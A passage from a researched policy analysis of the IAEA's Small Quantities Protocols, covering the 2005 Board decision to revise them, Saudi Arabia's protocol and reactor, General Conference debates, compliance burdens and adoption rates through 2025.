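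US and IAEA officials also told GAO that SQPs made it harder to detect shipments of nuclear material and equipment passing through a country. This is a weaker argument for changing the protocol, because the AP covers equipment such as centrifuge parts. These parts are not nuclear material, so a state does not list them in an initial report, and an inspector checking that report has no particular reason to look for them.

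### How much the lack of evidence proved

According to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Board that the agency had no credible information that any state with an SQP was working on nuclear weapons. He still thought the IAEA needed the right to verify in every state that had joined the NPT.

These positions are compatible, because a clean record means little if the IAEA is unlikely to notice a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that one SQP state in a hundred has hidden nuclear work. Finding nothing in a given country lowers the probability of hidden work there from 1% to about 0.1% if the IAEA would notice such work nine times out of ten, but only to about 0.9% if it would notice one time in ten.

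Nobody has published real detection rates for SQP states, but the IAEA's position was probably much closer to the second case than to the first. In 2003 it warned that it had very limited means of verifying that these states had no undeclared activities and were within their quantity limits. By mid-2005, only 20 of the 75 states with an SQP in force also had an AP in force. In the other 55, the IAEA had neither an initial report nor a right of access under an AP.

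### The Board's decisions of 2005

ElBaradei told the Board at its February 2005 meeting that the SQP was a remaining weakness in the safeguards system. The Secretariat began consulting member states that month. Governments were already worried about undeclared nuclear activity because safeguards work in Iran and Libya in 2004 had uncovered secret networks that supplied sensitive nuclear technology.

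ElBaradei put the case in writing on 13 May, in a report with the document number GOV/2005/33. He argued that even an AP would not close the gap, since the IAEA would still be unable to require an initial report, check its accuracy, obtain early design information or determine the status of a facility. He offered the Board two options:

- End the arrangement. The Board would approve no more SQPs and would call on states that had one to rescind it.
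- Keep the arrangement with a new text that restored the initial report and some inspections and excluded any state with an existing or planned facility.

ElBaradei preferred to end SQPs. States would then have had to send regular accounting reports and accept routine inspections, both of which the new text would continue to suspend. The IAEA would also no longer have had to check which states qualified for the exemption.

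The Board discussed the report in June. It agreed that the SQP in its existing form was a weakness but did not choose between the options. Instead, it asked the Secretariat for more information on what each would involve. At the same session it approved one more protocol with the original wording, for Saudi Arabia. In early September the Secretariat held a seminar in Vienna for all states with safeguards agreements. The seminar covered technical, legal and financial questions about the two options, according to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*.

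On 20 September the Board chose the revised text and decided to approve only that version from then on. It authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each state that had an SQP to bring the new wording into effect. It called on those states to complete the exchange as soon as possible and asked the Secretariat to help them set up and run their national accounting systems. Ten days later the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members, adopted a resolution that welcomed the decision to keep SQPs.

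### Why the Board kept the protocol

The IAEA's accounts of the September decision record what the Board chose but not why. The content of the two options suggests several reasons.

The revised text gave the Secretariat most of what it had asked for. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the revision removed the "key limitations" of the old text. Ending SQPs would have added only a few routine inspections and regular accounting reports, and the reports would have given the IAEA little information about a country whose inventory seldom changes.

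The same official also said that "only a few countries" with SQPs had existing or planned facilities. The Board could exclude those countries by changing the eligibility rule, without withdrawing the exemption from dozens of others that had no nuclear plants.

Ending SQPs would not have forced any state to give one up. Whether the Board ended or revised them, it needed the consent of governments that already had a protocol. A government that objected to submitting one initial report was unlikely to volunteer for the full set of procedures, so the Board could expect more states to agree if it asked for less.

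But governments could also decline the smaller request. A state that ignored it kept the original exemption, and the Board set no expiry date for that exemption.

### Saudi Arabia's reactor

Saudi Arabia later built a reactor under an original-text SQP, the situation the Secretariat had warned about. When it signed the protocol in June 2005, its Foreign Ministry said the kingdom had no nuclear facilities, reactors or fissionable material. The IAEA was then investigating whether Saudi Arabia had been a customer of the supply network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a former Pakistani nuclear official, but had found no evidence of secret nuclear work there.

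In November 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched construction of the kingdom's first research reactor, a small unit in Riyadh designed by the Argentine company INVAP. The protocol allowed this as long as the reactor contained no nuclear material. Under the revised text, the exemption would have ended with the decision to build.

The project was public, so the IAEA knew the reactor existed. But the SQP gave the agency no right to early design information or to inspections during construction.

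The reactor itself, with a planned power of about 30 kilowatts, was a minor proliferation risk. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes at most about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Running continuously at full power, this one would make no more than about 11 grams a year and would need more than 700 years to produce a significant quantity.

The kingdom's wider plans caused more concern. In September 2023 the crown prince told Fox News that Saudi Arabia "will have to get" a nuclear weapon if Iran obtained one, and the government's interest in enriching uranium was already a point of dispute with Israel. The same month, the Saudi energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference that the kingdom had decided to rescind its SQP. The Washington Institute, a US research centre on Middle East policy, said that the protocol greatly limited the IAEA's access and that "the appropriateness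 of this arrangement has long passed".

The rescission took another year. The IAEA lists it among the changes of 2024, and its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists it among those made between July 2024 and June 2025, so it happened in the second half of 2024. Under the revised text, the full agreement would have applied about six years earlier.

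The Saudi case confirms the Secretariat's argument about facilities, because a state with an original-text SQP built much of a reactor while the IAEA had no right to inspect it. The case does not show that Saudi Arabia hid anything or exceeded the protocol's quantity limits. Defenders of the old text can also point out that the protocol would have lapsed once fuel entered the reactor.

### Bolivia and Myanmar

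Bolivia also rescinded its SQP in 2024. It had been building a research reactor at El Alto with the Russian state company Rosatom. As with the Saudi reactor, the project had been announced, and the country's nuclear activity had grown beyond what its exemption was meant to cover.

The suspicions about Myanmar were more serious, but nobody has confirmed them. In 2010 the Democratic Voice of Burma, an exile-run broadcaster, published photographs and documents from a former army engineer, Sai Thein Win. They showed machine tools and metal parts that he linked to a secret nuclear programme. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who studied the material for the broadcaster, concluded that the equipment made sense only as part of an effort to build nuclear weapons. Other analysts thought it could have had ordinary industrial or military uses, and the government denied having such a programme.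 Myanmar had an original-text SQP and no AP in force, so IAEA inspectors had no right to visit the workshops.

The revised text would have helped only a little, because a government with a secret workshop would hardly list it in an initial report.

No state is publicly known to have used an original-text SQP to hide material above the quantity limits. The known cases of secret nuclear work from that period, in Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran, South Korea and Egypt, all happened in countries with a CSA and no SQP. This may be because countries without a nuclear industry rarely have the people and equipment for such work, or because the IAEA was better placed to find it where it could inspect. Both explanations are probably true, but the record cannot show how much each contributes.

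### Why the IAEA stopped drawing conclusions

For many years the IAEA drew a safeguards conclusion for states with the original text, as it did for other states with CSAs, but it later stopped. Its 2025 report gives two reasons: the gaps in the original text "significantly" affect the IAEA's ability to reach a credible conclusion, and a long time has passed since the Board authorised the exchange of letters in 2005.

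The suspension of reports and inspections dates from 1974, so it cannot by itself explain why the IAEA changed its practice decades later. By citing states' delay in amending their protocols, the agency acknowledged that it had accepted limited evidence while they had time to make the changes, and that it was no longer willing to do so.

The change had taken effect by the time the agency published its results for 2024, though it did not say there which year was the first. The total of 15 states without a conclusion hides an overlap that the other published figures reveal:

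| States with a CSA, results for 2024 | With an AP | Without an AP |
|---|---|---|
| All states where the IAEA applied safeguards | 137 | 45 |
| States with a safeguards conclusion | 136 | 31 |
| States without one | 1 | 14 |

All 15 had the original text, and 14 of them had no AP in force. A conclusion about those 14 would have rested almost entirely on trade reports and outside information.

The practice continued in the results for 2025. In June 2026 the European Union told the Board it noted "with concern" that the IAEA could not draw conclusions for states with the outdated protocol. Australia urged the remaining states to amend or rescind their protocols as soon as possible (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). The IAEA had counted 13 such states at the end of June 2025.

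When the IAEA draws no conclusion about a state, it is not accusing that state of wrongdoing. For 2025 the agency was also unable to draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several nuclear facilities, and the European Union blamed Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. A small state with the original text, by contrast, may have answered every question that its agreement allows the IAEA to ask. Its government still loses the benefit that safeguards are supposed to bring, a credible statement to its neighbours that its nuclear material is in peaceful use.

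### Whether inspections help without an additional protocol

Critics of the revision can accept everything the Secretariat said about the original text and still doubt that the new one achieves much. A government that wants to hide nuclear material can leave it out of the initial report, and inspectors then confirm the material it did declare, such as a hospital's depleted uranium. On this view, the revision adds paperwork for honest governments but uncovers little concealed material unless the governments hiding it also accept an Additional Protocol.

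The discoveries of 2004 support this view. South Korea disclosed its experiments while preparing its first declaration under an AP. The IAEA found evidence of past undeclared work in Egypt by reading what current and former nuclear officials had published, and inspectors then followed up. Both countries had long been subject to routine inspections, which go further than anything in the revised SQP.

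ElBaradei largely agreed that the AP was important. In *Tackling the Nuclear Dilemma*, an early 2005 interview with Arms Control Today, he said that undeclared activity had become "the preferred route" and that he could not do his job adequately without the AP. In line with this view, the agency's planners now rely mainly on complementary access and the analysis of information at headquarters to look for undeclared steps that a state might take towards a weapon.

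The Additional Protocol has limits too. Inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access, and IAEA officials told GAO that visas and travel to remote sites could delay them further. A panel of outside experts found in 2004 that the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared activities was still largely untested.

The Secretariat answered that an AP and the revised SQP serve different purposes. An AP gives inspectors access to more places, but if the original SQP remains in force, the IAEA still has no verified list of the country's nuclear material. An inspector who finds 200 kg of uranium in a warehouse cannot tell from the state's accounts whether it belongs there. If the state has submitted an initial report, the agency can compare the find with the list in that report and ask about any difference. The agency can also compare the list with other countries' export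 records, and if the state has left material off the list, the omission is a breach that the Board can act on.

North Korea provides the best evidence for this answer. It concluded its CSA in 1992 and declared its nuclear material. Inspectors then took samples from equipment at the declared sites, and the results did not match the declaration. The IAEA determined that North Korea might have separated plutonium more recently, and in much larger quantities, than it had admitted. Inspectors found this discrepancy by checking a declaration, before APs existed.

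That success depended on conditions that a small state would rarely meet. North Korea had declared plants whose equipment carried traces of past work, while an SQP state may have nothing to declare except shielding and a few laboratory samples. Checking that declaration might reveal careless accounting or an unreported purchase, but would be much less likely to expose a hidden enrichment workshop. The critics are right that the revised text is a weak tool for finding secret programmes. It does let the IAEA test whether a state qualifies for lighter duties, at least as far as its declared material goes.

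## The case against tightening the protocol

A government could oppose a stricter text even if it accepted that the IAEA had no way to check the original exemption. In 2005 Saudi Arabia said it would accept extra duties only if every other state with an SQP did too. Another argument was that the IAEA cannot rewrite a protocol alone, because a protocol is an agreement between the agency and a state. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objected more broadly to new demands on states without nuclear weapons while nuclear-armed states were slow to disarm.

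### The Saudi request

Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 but did not conclude the CSA that Article III requires. In spring 2005 it asked the IAEA for a CSA and an SQP together. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that in February the Secretariat had already sent Board members a confidential report recommending that the agency sign no new SQPs and ask existing holders to give theirs up. According to the report, 86 countries had signed SQPs, though some of these were not yet in force.

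The United States tried to persuade the Saudi government to drop the request, or at least put it on hold until the Board had settled its policy. It also suggested compromises, several of which Mark Goodman of the State Department described in PBS News Hour's *Pending IAEA-Saudi Agreement May Undermine NPT Goals* (2005). Saudi Arabia could announce that it would allow inspections beyond the protocol, promise to adopt the stricter text once it existed, or wait for that text before signing.

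The European Union made its own request to Saudi Arabia in Riyadh on Sunday 12 June, the day before the Board's meeting opened. The Dutch were to deliver it because Luxembourg, which held the EU presidency, had no embassy there. Accounts of the request differ. Dawn reported that a European diplomat said beforehand that the EU wanted Saudi Arabia to sign the CSA without the SQP. According to Dawn, an EU diplomat afterwards described the request as a "gesture of good faith", under which the kingdom could sign the SQP but would allow full inspections anyway. Australia also pressed for a compromise.

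At the start of June, an EU diplomat said the Saudis were ready to announce that they would allow inspections beyond the protocol, though it was unclear how intrusive these would be. By mid-June the offer was conditional. According to a confidential EU memo reported by Fox News, the Saudi deputy foreign minister, Prince Turki bin Mohammed bin Saud al-Kabira, offered the agency "additional information" only if every other state with an SQP also provided it. EU diplomats said the same condition applied to inspections, so it is unclear whether the kingdom was offering access or only information.

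Developing and non-aligned countries supported Saudi Arabia's right to an SQP, but some of their diplomats thought a compromise was possible. One official described a proposal for Saudi Arabia to sign the protocol and promise the IAEA access whenever it asked. Another did not see why that should be a problem, unless the Saudis felt it would damage their "prestige and credibility".

Saudi delegates repeated their condition in the closed Board meeting. On 16 June the Board approved the agreement and the protocol without any of the concessions Western governments had sought.

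### Why the Board approved a text it was about to replace

At the same session the Board discussed ElBaradei's proposal to end or revise the SQP, so its members knew that the original text might not last. But under the agency's practice, any state that signed a CSA and met the conditions for an SQP received one automatically if it wanted one. An expert on IAEA policy told PBS that the agency had no choice about submitting the request and could hardly treat Saudi Arabia differently from everyone else.

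This entitlement came from the Board's own policy. Neither the NPT nor INFCIRC/153 gives a state a right to an SQP, so the Board was free to change the terms for future applicants, as it did in September. In June, however, it had not yet decided whether to end the protocol or revise it. Refusing Saudi Arabia then would have meant applying a rule to one country before the Board had adopted it.

The Secretariat had criticised the text, but it had a practical reason to urge approval. It wanted Saudi Arabia to meet its NPT obligation to have a safeguards agreement. Without a CSA, the kingdom had no duties towards the agency, and even a CSA with an original-text SQP would give it some.

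The Board could have postponed the request. Diplomats predicted in early June that a formal change of policy would take months or years, but the Board made the change 96 days after approving the Saudi protocol. The Saudi agreement did not take effect until January 2009, so in hindsight, waiting until September would have done little harm if Saudi Arabia had then accepted the revised text. The Board could not count on Saudi acceptance, because the country had already gone more than sixteen years without a safeguards agreement and might have abandoned this one.

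Approving the old text had a cost too, which became clear when Saudi Arabia later began building a reactor under it.

### Equal treatment

Saudi Arabia had good grounds to complain that other governments were singling it out. Nobody had shown that the kingdom failed either of the conditions for an SQP. A European diplomat said Western governments were concerned less about the Saudi nuclear programme than about "the significance of the Saudi role in the region", where the IAEA was investigating Iran. Regional importance has never been a condition for an SQP, and about 75 other states already had one in force.

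Saudi Arabia was also moving towards compliance. In May 2005 the United States counted 39 NPT parties that had not yet concluded a CSA, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2006). Saudi Arabia was about to conclude one, on the same terms as dozens of countries before it.

These points are arguments against a special rule for Saudi Arabia, not for keeping the old text. The Board could treat all SQP states equally by asking each to accept the stricter text, and both of ElBaradei's options applied to all of them.

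Equal treatment can even be an argument for more inspection. Some years later Iran, which had no SQP, complained to the Board that Saudi Arabia was still exempt from hosting inspectors under its protocol. The International Crisis Group quotes Iran's representative as calling the Saudi nuclear programme "very non-transparent". Iran had an obvious interest in drawing attention to a rival, but it was right about the protocol.

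The September decision did create a new inequality. A state that requested an SQP in 2006 could get only the revised text, while a state with identical holdings that had signed in 1980 kept the original until it agreed to change it. The newer signatory could fairly complain, and the natural remedy was to update the older protocols.

Saudi Arabia's condition would have made that remedy hard to achieve. If 75 other states each independently had a 99% chance of accepting extra duties, the chance that all would accept would be 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about 2%. The problem is worse if several governments set the same condition, because each waits for the others and a single refusal stops them all. A government worried about being singled out could have promised to accept the duties once most other SQP states had done so, or once its neighbours had. Saudi Arabia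 gave up its protocol in 2024, while more than a dozen other states still had the original text.

The kingdom also had a practical objection. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Second Meeting* (2006), its delegate, Al-Athel, told the agency's General Conference on 26 September 2005 that SQPs reduced the cost of safeguards and that the proposal to stop adopting them needed "an objective comprehensive study". But the Board had decided six days earlier to keep the SQP in a revised form, which left routine inspections suspended. The savings from SQPs were also modest.

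In the same speech, Al-Athel called for stronger safeguards on every Middle Eastern country with nuclear technology, and he named Israel. Saudi Arabia wanted inspections to depend on a country's nuclear activity, and it said it had no activity that warranted them. That position is coherent, but the IAEA could not test Saudi Arabia's claim about its own activity under the protocol's original text.

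### Changing a protocol already in force

The Board cannot rewrite an agreement already in force, though it can decide which agreements to approve in future. Under paragraph 23 of INFCIRC/153, either side can ask for consultations on an amendment, and both must agree to any change. An SQP state therefore has to discuss a proposal if the agency asks, but may reject it.

The agency replaces the original text with the revised one through an exchange of letters. The Director General proposes the new wording in a letter to the government. If the government replies that it accepts, the two letters together amend the protocol. A government that no longer wants an SQP can instead agree with the agency to rescind it.

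| Situation | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state asks for its first SQP | The state and the Board, which has approved only the revised text since 20 September 2005 | Revised SQP, or a CSA without one |
| A state has the original text and qualifies for the revised text | The state and the IAEA, by exchange of letters | Revised SQP |
| A state wants to end its SQP | The state and the IAEA, by agreement | All of Part II applies |
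| A state no longer meets the conditions of its SQP | Nobody, because the protocol itself provides for this | All of Part II applies |

The consent requirement protects countries that have little other influence over the rules. The Board has only 35 members, and some states with SQPs do not belong to the IAEA, so they can neither sit on the Board nor vote at the General Conference. If the Board could add inspections to their agreements on its own, they would have no say. Other governments would also have reason to hesitate before signing an agreement whose terms the Board could change later.

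Consent explains why the two texts have existed side by side since 2005, and why a government that keeps the original breaks no rule. It does not show that the original text was sound, because a valid agreement can do its job badly and remain valid after one party notices.

The argument also does not help a state that has never had an SQP. The Board takes nothing away from such a state by offering it only the revised text, and the state can still choose a CSA without an SQP.

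The IAEA needs a state's agreement before it can inspect under new terms, but it can decide for itself what conclusions its evidence supports. When it stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for states with the original text, it changed its own practice and left their legal duties as they were. A government that refuses the exchange of letters cannot require the IAEA to draw a safeguards conclusion for it.

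### The General Conference debates of 2005 and 2006

The General Conference could not amend the protocols either, but it could encourage states to accept the change. Its members negotiate resolutions in the Committee of the Whole, which every delegation can attend. On 28 September 2005 Austria introduced a draft resolution on safeguards to the committee. The chairman, Stratford of the United States, proposed sending the draft straight to a working group because of the experience of previous years, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Third Meeting* (2005). The committee agreed, and Ambassador Donoghue of Ireland chaired the group.

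Donoghue reported back the next day. The IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Meeting* (2006), which covers that session, lists the changes the group had agreed, including one to the paragraph on SQPs. The new wording encouraged states to act "consistent with the Board decision of 20 September 2005 with regard to SQPs" and asked the Secretariat to help SQP states, including those outside the IAEA, with their national accounting systems "through available resources". Donoghue did not say who had asked for the change.

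No delegation spoke against the SQP paragraph on either day the committee considered the draft. Some may still have been unhappy with it, since the bargaining had taken place in the working group. But the only paragraph the group had left in dispute was operative paragraph 3, which urged all states without a CSA in force to bring one into force.

The negotiators changed the language on the AP much more heavily than the language on the SQP. The draft affirmed that a CSA together with an AP "now represents the verification standard". The agreed version only noted that the two represent the "enhanced verification standard" for a state that has both in force. They also deleted a phrase about adopting the AP as the norm for checking compliance with the NPT. Some governments evidently wanted to keep a clear distinction between what the treaty requires and what a state may choose to accept, and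 they seem to have been less worried about the SQP.

The final resolution was still gentle with SQP states. In the IAEA text, the conference "urges" states without a CSA to bring one into force and "requests" states to sign an AP promptly. It only "encourages" SQP states to exchange letters with the agency as soon as possible, although the Board had called on them to do so ten days earlier.

The conference voted separately on operative paragraph 3, with 79 delegations in favour, two against and one abstaining. India and Pakistan, neither of which belonged to the NPT, explained their votes against it in the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Meeting* (2005). India objected that the paragraph appeared to impose the treaty's duties on states outside it, and its delegate called signing a treaty a "sovereign decision". Pakistan's delegate said the text ignored the different safeguards commitments of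 member states. Both appealed to consent, but to defend their position outside the NPT. The conference then adopted the whole resolution without a vote.

The 2006 debate followed almost the same course. Austria again introduced the draft and pointed out that its preamble, unlike any earlier draft's, gave the number of states that had agreed to amend their SQPs (IAEA, *Record of the First Meeting*, 2006). The committee again sent the text to a working group, this time under Lundby of Norway. Two days later he reported consensus on everything except operative paragraph 3 (IAEA, *Record of the Sixth Meeting*, 2006). India and Pakistan had reservations about that paragraph, and no delegation objected to the SQP wording.

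The conference's wording in 2005 may help to explain the lack of open opposition. It welcomed the Board's decision that the SQP "should remain part of the Agency's safeguards system", with the modifications. An IAEA draft resolution for the 2007 conference repeated the phrase. Governments that had feared losing the SQP altogether could read this as an assurance that small states would keep lighter duties.

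### Disarmament and the wider bargain

The five-yearly conference to review the NPT ended in May 2005 without agreement on anything of substance. In a message to the IAEA's General Conference that year, the UN Secretary-General called that September's United Nations summit "a failure" on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Meeting* (2005). These outcomes gave governments that thought the nuclear-weapon states were neglecting their promise to disarm new reasons to say so.

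Speaking for the non-aligned parties at the May conference, Malaysia said the group did not want the effort to bring every state under a CSA to give way to "additional measures and restrictions on non-nuclear-weapon States". It asked for a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary measures and wanted the nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards themselves.

Other delegations took up the same themes the next day, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2006). Egypt said that the treaty obliged its parties to accept comprehensive safeguards but not to conclude an Additional Protocol. Cuba criticised a Security Council resolution for concentrating on the spread of weapons to new owners while neglecting existing arsenals.

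None of these statements mentioned the SQP, and the Board had not yet discussed whether to revise it. But their argument would apply to it. An SQP state may hold at most one eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The nuclear-weapon states have thousands of warheads between them, and the NPT does not require them to accept safeguards. The United States told the May conference that it would accept the same safeguards on its civil nuclear activities as other states, but excluded anything of direct national security significance. A country whose only nuclear material is in a hospital could see a request for an initial report and a right to inspect as attention to the wrong states.

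The objection fits the Additional Protocol better than the revised SQP. The Additional Protocol adds new duties, whereas the revised SQP only restores procedures that non-nuclear-weapon states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and no SQP were already following. A state with the original text may refuse the revision but is bound by it after accepting, so Malaysia's distinction between legal and voluntary measures does not settle whether the objection applies to the revision.

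Non-aligned governments also drew different conclusions from the imbalance. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, told the May conference that giving the IAEA comprehensive information and access was a considerable burden, but it thought the prospect of disarmament and non-proliferation outweighed that burden.

Austria, which is not a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, took both positions in the same week. On 26 September its delegate told the General Conference that lasting progress on non-proliferation would be possible only with "tangible results in nuclear disarmament". Two days later Austria introduced the resolution that encouraged states to amend their SQPs. A government can therefore hold the nuclear-weapon states to their promise while supporting the revised text.

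The argument is stronger as a prediction of how governments will behave. Libya gave up its secret weapons programme in December 2003. In September 2005 its delegate complained to the General Conference that it had received neither security guarantees nor offers of help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. He said that states that had considered following Libya's example were reconsidering. He was asking for assistance, so he had an interest in saying this, but governments do watch what others receive for their concessions.

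A small state gains little bargaining power by withholding an initial report in protest, because the nuclear-weapon states lose almost nothing. Its neighbours have the most reason to want the report, and most of them have no nuclear weapons either.

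## How heavy the duties are and why adoption took twenty years

A state that gives up the original text must submit an initial report, keep it updated and accept occasional inspections. Saudi Arabia argued that the SQP saved money, while the IAEA describes the revised duties as work for a few officials who mostly do other things. The cost depends largely on whether a government already has the national accounting system that the original text required. A government that has run the system since its CSA took effect has little to add. One that never created it must do so now, which makes the revised text look more expensive than it is.

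### The first year

An island state's only nuclear material might be the depleted uranium shielding in a hospital's cobalt-60 cancer machine and in a transport container at an engineering firm. Its government first needs an authority with the legal power to license both users, check their records and penalise false reports. In its guide for SQP states, the IAEA suggests giving this job to the office that already handles radiation safety. Two people with other duties may be enough, and each can cover for the other. A country that mines uranium and often exports it may need more than five people.

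The officials then look for the material, and they can do much of the inventory from records. They can start with the national register of radioactive sources, because machines with strong sources often contain depleted uranium shielding. The supplier's documents should state the quantity, and an appendix to the guide lists the amounts in common models.

The initial report goes on a standard form. A government can start preparing it well before the 30-day deadline begins to run, because the text takes effect only when the IAEA receives the government's letter of acceptance. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Fiji and the Agency* (2024), Fiji's prime minister wrote on 5 April 2024 and the letter arrived on 15 April. The 30 days ran from the end of April, so Fiji's report was due by 30 May, but its officials could have started the search months before the prime minister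 signed.

The first list does not have to be perfect either. The IAEA expects the state to make all reasonable efforts, but notes that states commonly discover more material later, for example when a laboratory clears out its cupboards. The state then reports the additional material in an update.

The government also has to name a contact for the IAEA, settle the Subsidiary Arrangements and decide how inspectors will get visas and access. If the IAEA exempts the shielding from safeguards, the authority must still keep track of it and arrange for safeguards to apply again before anyone exports it.

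### A quiet year, and how often inspectors come

If the hospital and the firm keep the same equipment in the second year, the state does not have to update its inventory under its CSA. The yearly report on imports and exports covers only shipments that took place, so the state has little or nothing to report. The IAEA may send a letter listing what its own records show for the country, and an official checks the figures. The larger task is inspecting licence holders within the country, which the IAEA advises the authority to do periodically.

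A state with an AP has more to do, because it must submit an update to its AP declarations even when nothing has changed. A government that adopts both instruments together may blame the SQP for paperwork that comes from the AP.

Visits from the IAEA are rare. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That averages about 16 per state, but most of the work is in countries with large nuclear industries.

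Older figures give a better idea of how many inspections small states receive. In its implementation report for 2018, the IAEA (2019) counted 135 inspections across the 45 states that had a CSA but no AP. The group included many SQP states, but also Argentina, which has power reactors. It had 79 facilities in total. If each facility received at least one inspection, at most 56 were left for the group's hospitals, laboratories and other small locations, or about 1.2 per state. The true figure was probably lower, because a large facility receives several inspections a year and the states with the original text received none.

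Keeping trained people may be harder than doing the work. The IAEA acknowledges in its guide that qualified staff are difficult to retain, and a two-person office can lose half its expertise when someone changes jobs. Antigua and Barbuda, which adopted the revised text in March 2012, hosted a week-long regional conference in December 2025 on reporting inventories under that text, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua hosting regional conference on nuclear material inventory* (2025). States in the region evidently still wanted help with the form, even though it is short.

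### The adoption record

The table counts states that have a CSA in force and an SQP in operation. The April 2022 figures come from Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, and the June 2025 figures come from the IAEA. The September 2020 and May 2023 figures are derived from the dates in the IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), a list of the agency's letters and each state's reply.

| Date | States with the original text | States with the revised text |
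|---|---|---|
| End of 2005 | 76 | 0 |
| September 2020 | 31 | 63 |
| April 2022 | 26 | 70 |
| May 2023 | 22 | 78 |
| End of 2024 | 15 | 83 or 84 |
| June 2025 | 13 | 86 |

The total grew from 76 to 99 because more states concluded their first CSA after 2005. Most of them, including Kenya, Angola and Qatar, received the revised text. The revised column therefore overstates how many governments changed an existing protocol.

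The counting rule leaves out several protocols that appear on the IAEA's list. France, the Netherlands and the United States have SQPs that cover only overseas territories. Cyprus and Ireland's separate agreements are suspended because both countries come under the European Union's joint agreement with the IAEA. In the year to June 2025, six states amended or rescinded an original-text protocol, but the number in the table fell by only five because one of the six was Cyprus, which the rule excludes.

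Of the 22 states with the original text in May 2023, seven are known to have changed by June 2025. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia rescinded theirs. The other 15 were:

- in the Caribbean region, Barbados, Dominica, Grenada, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago;
- in the Pacific, Kiribati, Nauru, Samoa and the Solomon Islands;
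- in Asia, Bhutan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar, Nepal and Yemen;
- in Africa, Sierra Leone.

Two of these 15 had also adopted the revised text by June 2025, and the remaining 13 kept the original.

The number has probably fallen a little since the June 2025 count. In June 2026 the European Union praised the states that had amended their protocols during 2025, some of which may have done so after that count. Neither its statement nor that of Australia's mission in Vienna gave the number of states that had yet to amend theirs.

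### How long individual states took

The IAEA's list shows very different speeds.

| State | Letter from the IAEA | Amendment took effect | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy See | 5 September 2006 | 11 September 2006 | 6 days |
| Palau | 9 December 2005 | 15 March 2006 | 3 months |
| Mali | 12 December 2005 | 18 April 2006 | 4 months |
| Singapore | 12 December 2005 | 31 March 2008 | 2 years 3 months |
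| Iceland | 12 December 2005 | 15 March 2010 | 4 years 3 months |
| Kuwait | 15 December 2005 | 26 July 2013 | 7 years 7 months |
| United States (territories) | 11 December 2006 | 3 July 2018 | 11 years 6 months |
| Ethiopia | 12 December 2005 | 2 July 2019 | 13 years 6 months |

Forty-four of the listed amendments followed a letter the agency sent in 2005 or 2006, and the median wait was just under four years. That figure understates the typical delay because the list does not always give the date of the agency's first approach. It shows a letter to Fiji dated 8 September 2020, but Fiji's acceptance refers to one dated 10 December 2005. Counted from that earlier letter, Fiji took more than 18 years. Many of the other states listed with letters from September 2020 had probably also received one years earlier.

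The very short waits are also doubtful evidence of a quick decision. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia explain that a government usually contacts the IAEA informally before the exchange of letters. The Holy See's six-day wait may mean only that the two sides had already agreed when the agency wrote.

Counting from the Board's decision in September 2005 avoids both problems. The list has 88 entries, including territories and agreements not yet in force. Half of the entries had an amended protocol by July 2018, nearly 13 years after the decision.

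Thirty-two of the amendments came between 2006 and 2011, ten between 2012 and 2017, and 19 between 2018 and 2022. The governments that found the change easiest probably amended their protocols early.

### Why governments waited

Open objection explains few of the known delays. Saudi Arabia said it would accept extra duties only if every other SQP state did, but Oman did not object to the new text. Oman signed an agreement to amend its protocol on 7 December 2016, yet the amendment took effect sometime between July 2024 and June 2025. Domestic procedure most likely caused the delay of at least seven and a half years.

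Amending a protocol can be slow even when nobody objects. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, spoke to representatives of states that had amended theirs. They report that several ministries that seldom work together may all have to approve the change. The IAEA then needs a signed paper original, usually from the head of state or the foreign minister. Progress often depends on a "safeguards champion", an official or small group that understands the subject and pushes the papers through. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia also found that adopting an AP at the same time saves effort, because both require a government to find out what its companies and research institutes are doing.

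These accounts come from states that eventually adopted the revised text, so they are better evidence of why states delayed than of why a state might refuse.

Lack of staff was common. According to the same brief, a quarter of the states with an SQP in operation had not named a contact for safeguards matters at the end of 2021. That is about 24 states, close to the number that still had the original text, but the figure covers states with either version and the two groups may not overlap much. If a state has no contact, a letter from the IAEA may reach a ministry where nobody knows what an SQP is.

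But poverty and small size do not predict delay well. Mali and Palau replied within months, while Iceland took more than four years. In 2005 the United States pressed Saudi Arabia to accept more inspection, yet it took over eleven years to amend its own SQP, which covers American territories in the zone of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States had enough lawyers and nuclear experts, so the change was probably just a low priority.

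IAEA membership shows a clearer pattern. The guide for SQP states lists the agency's members as of April 2013, which can be compared with the amendment dates. The comparison excludes the French and American protocols.

| Group | States | Outside the IAEA in April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amended between 2006 and 2011 | 32 | 3 |
| Amended between 2012 and 2022 | 27 | 10 |
| The 15 states named above | 15 | 8 |

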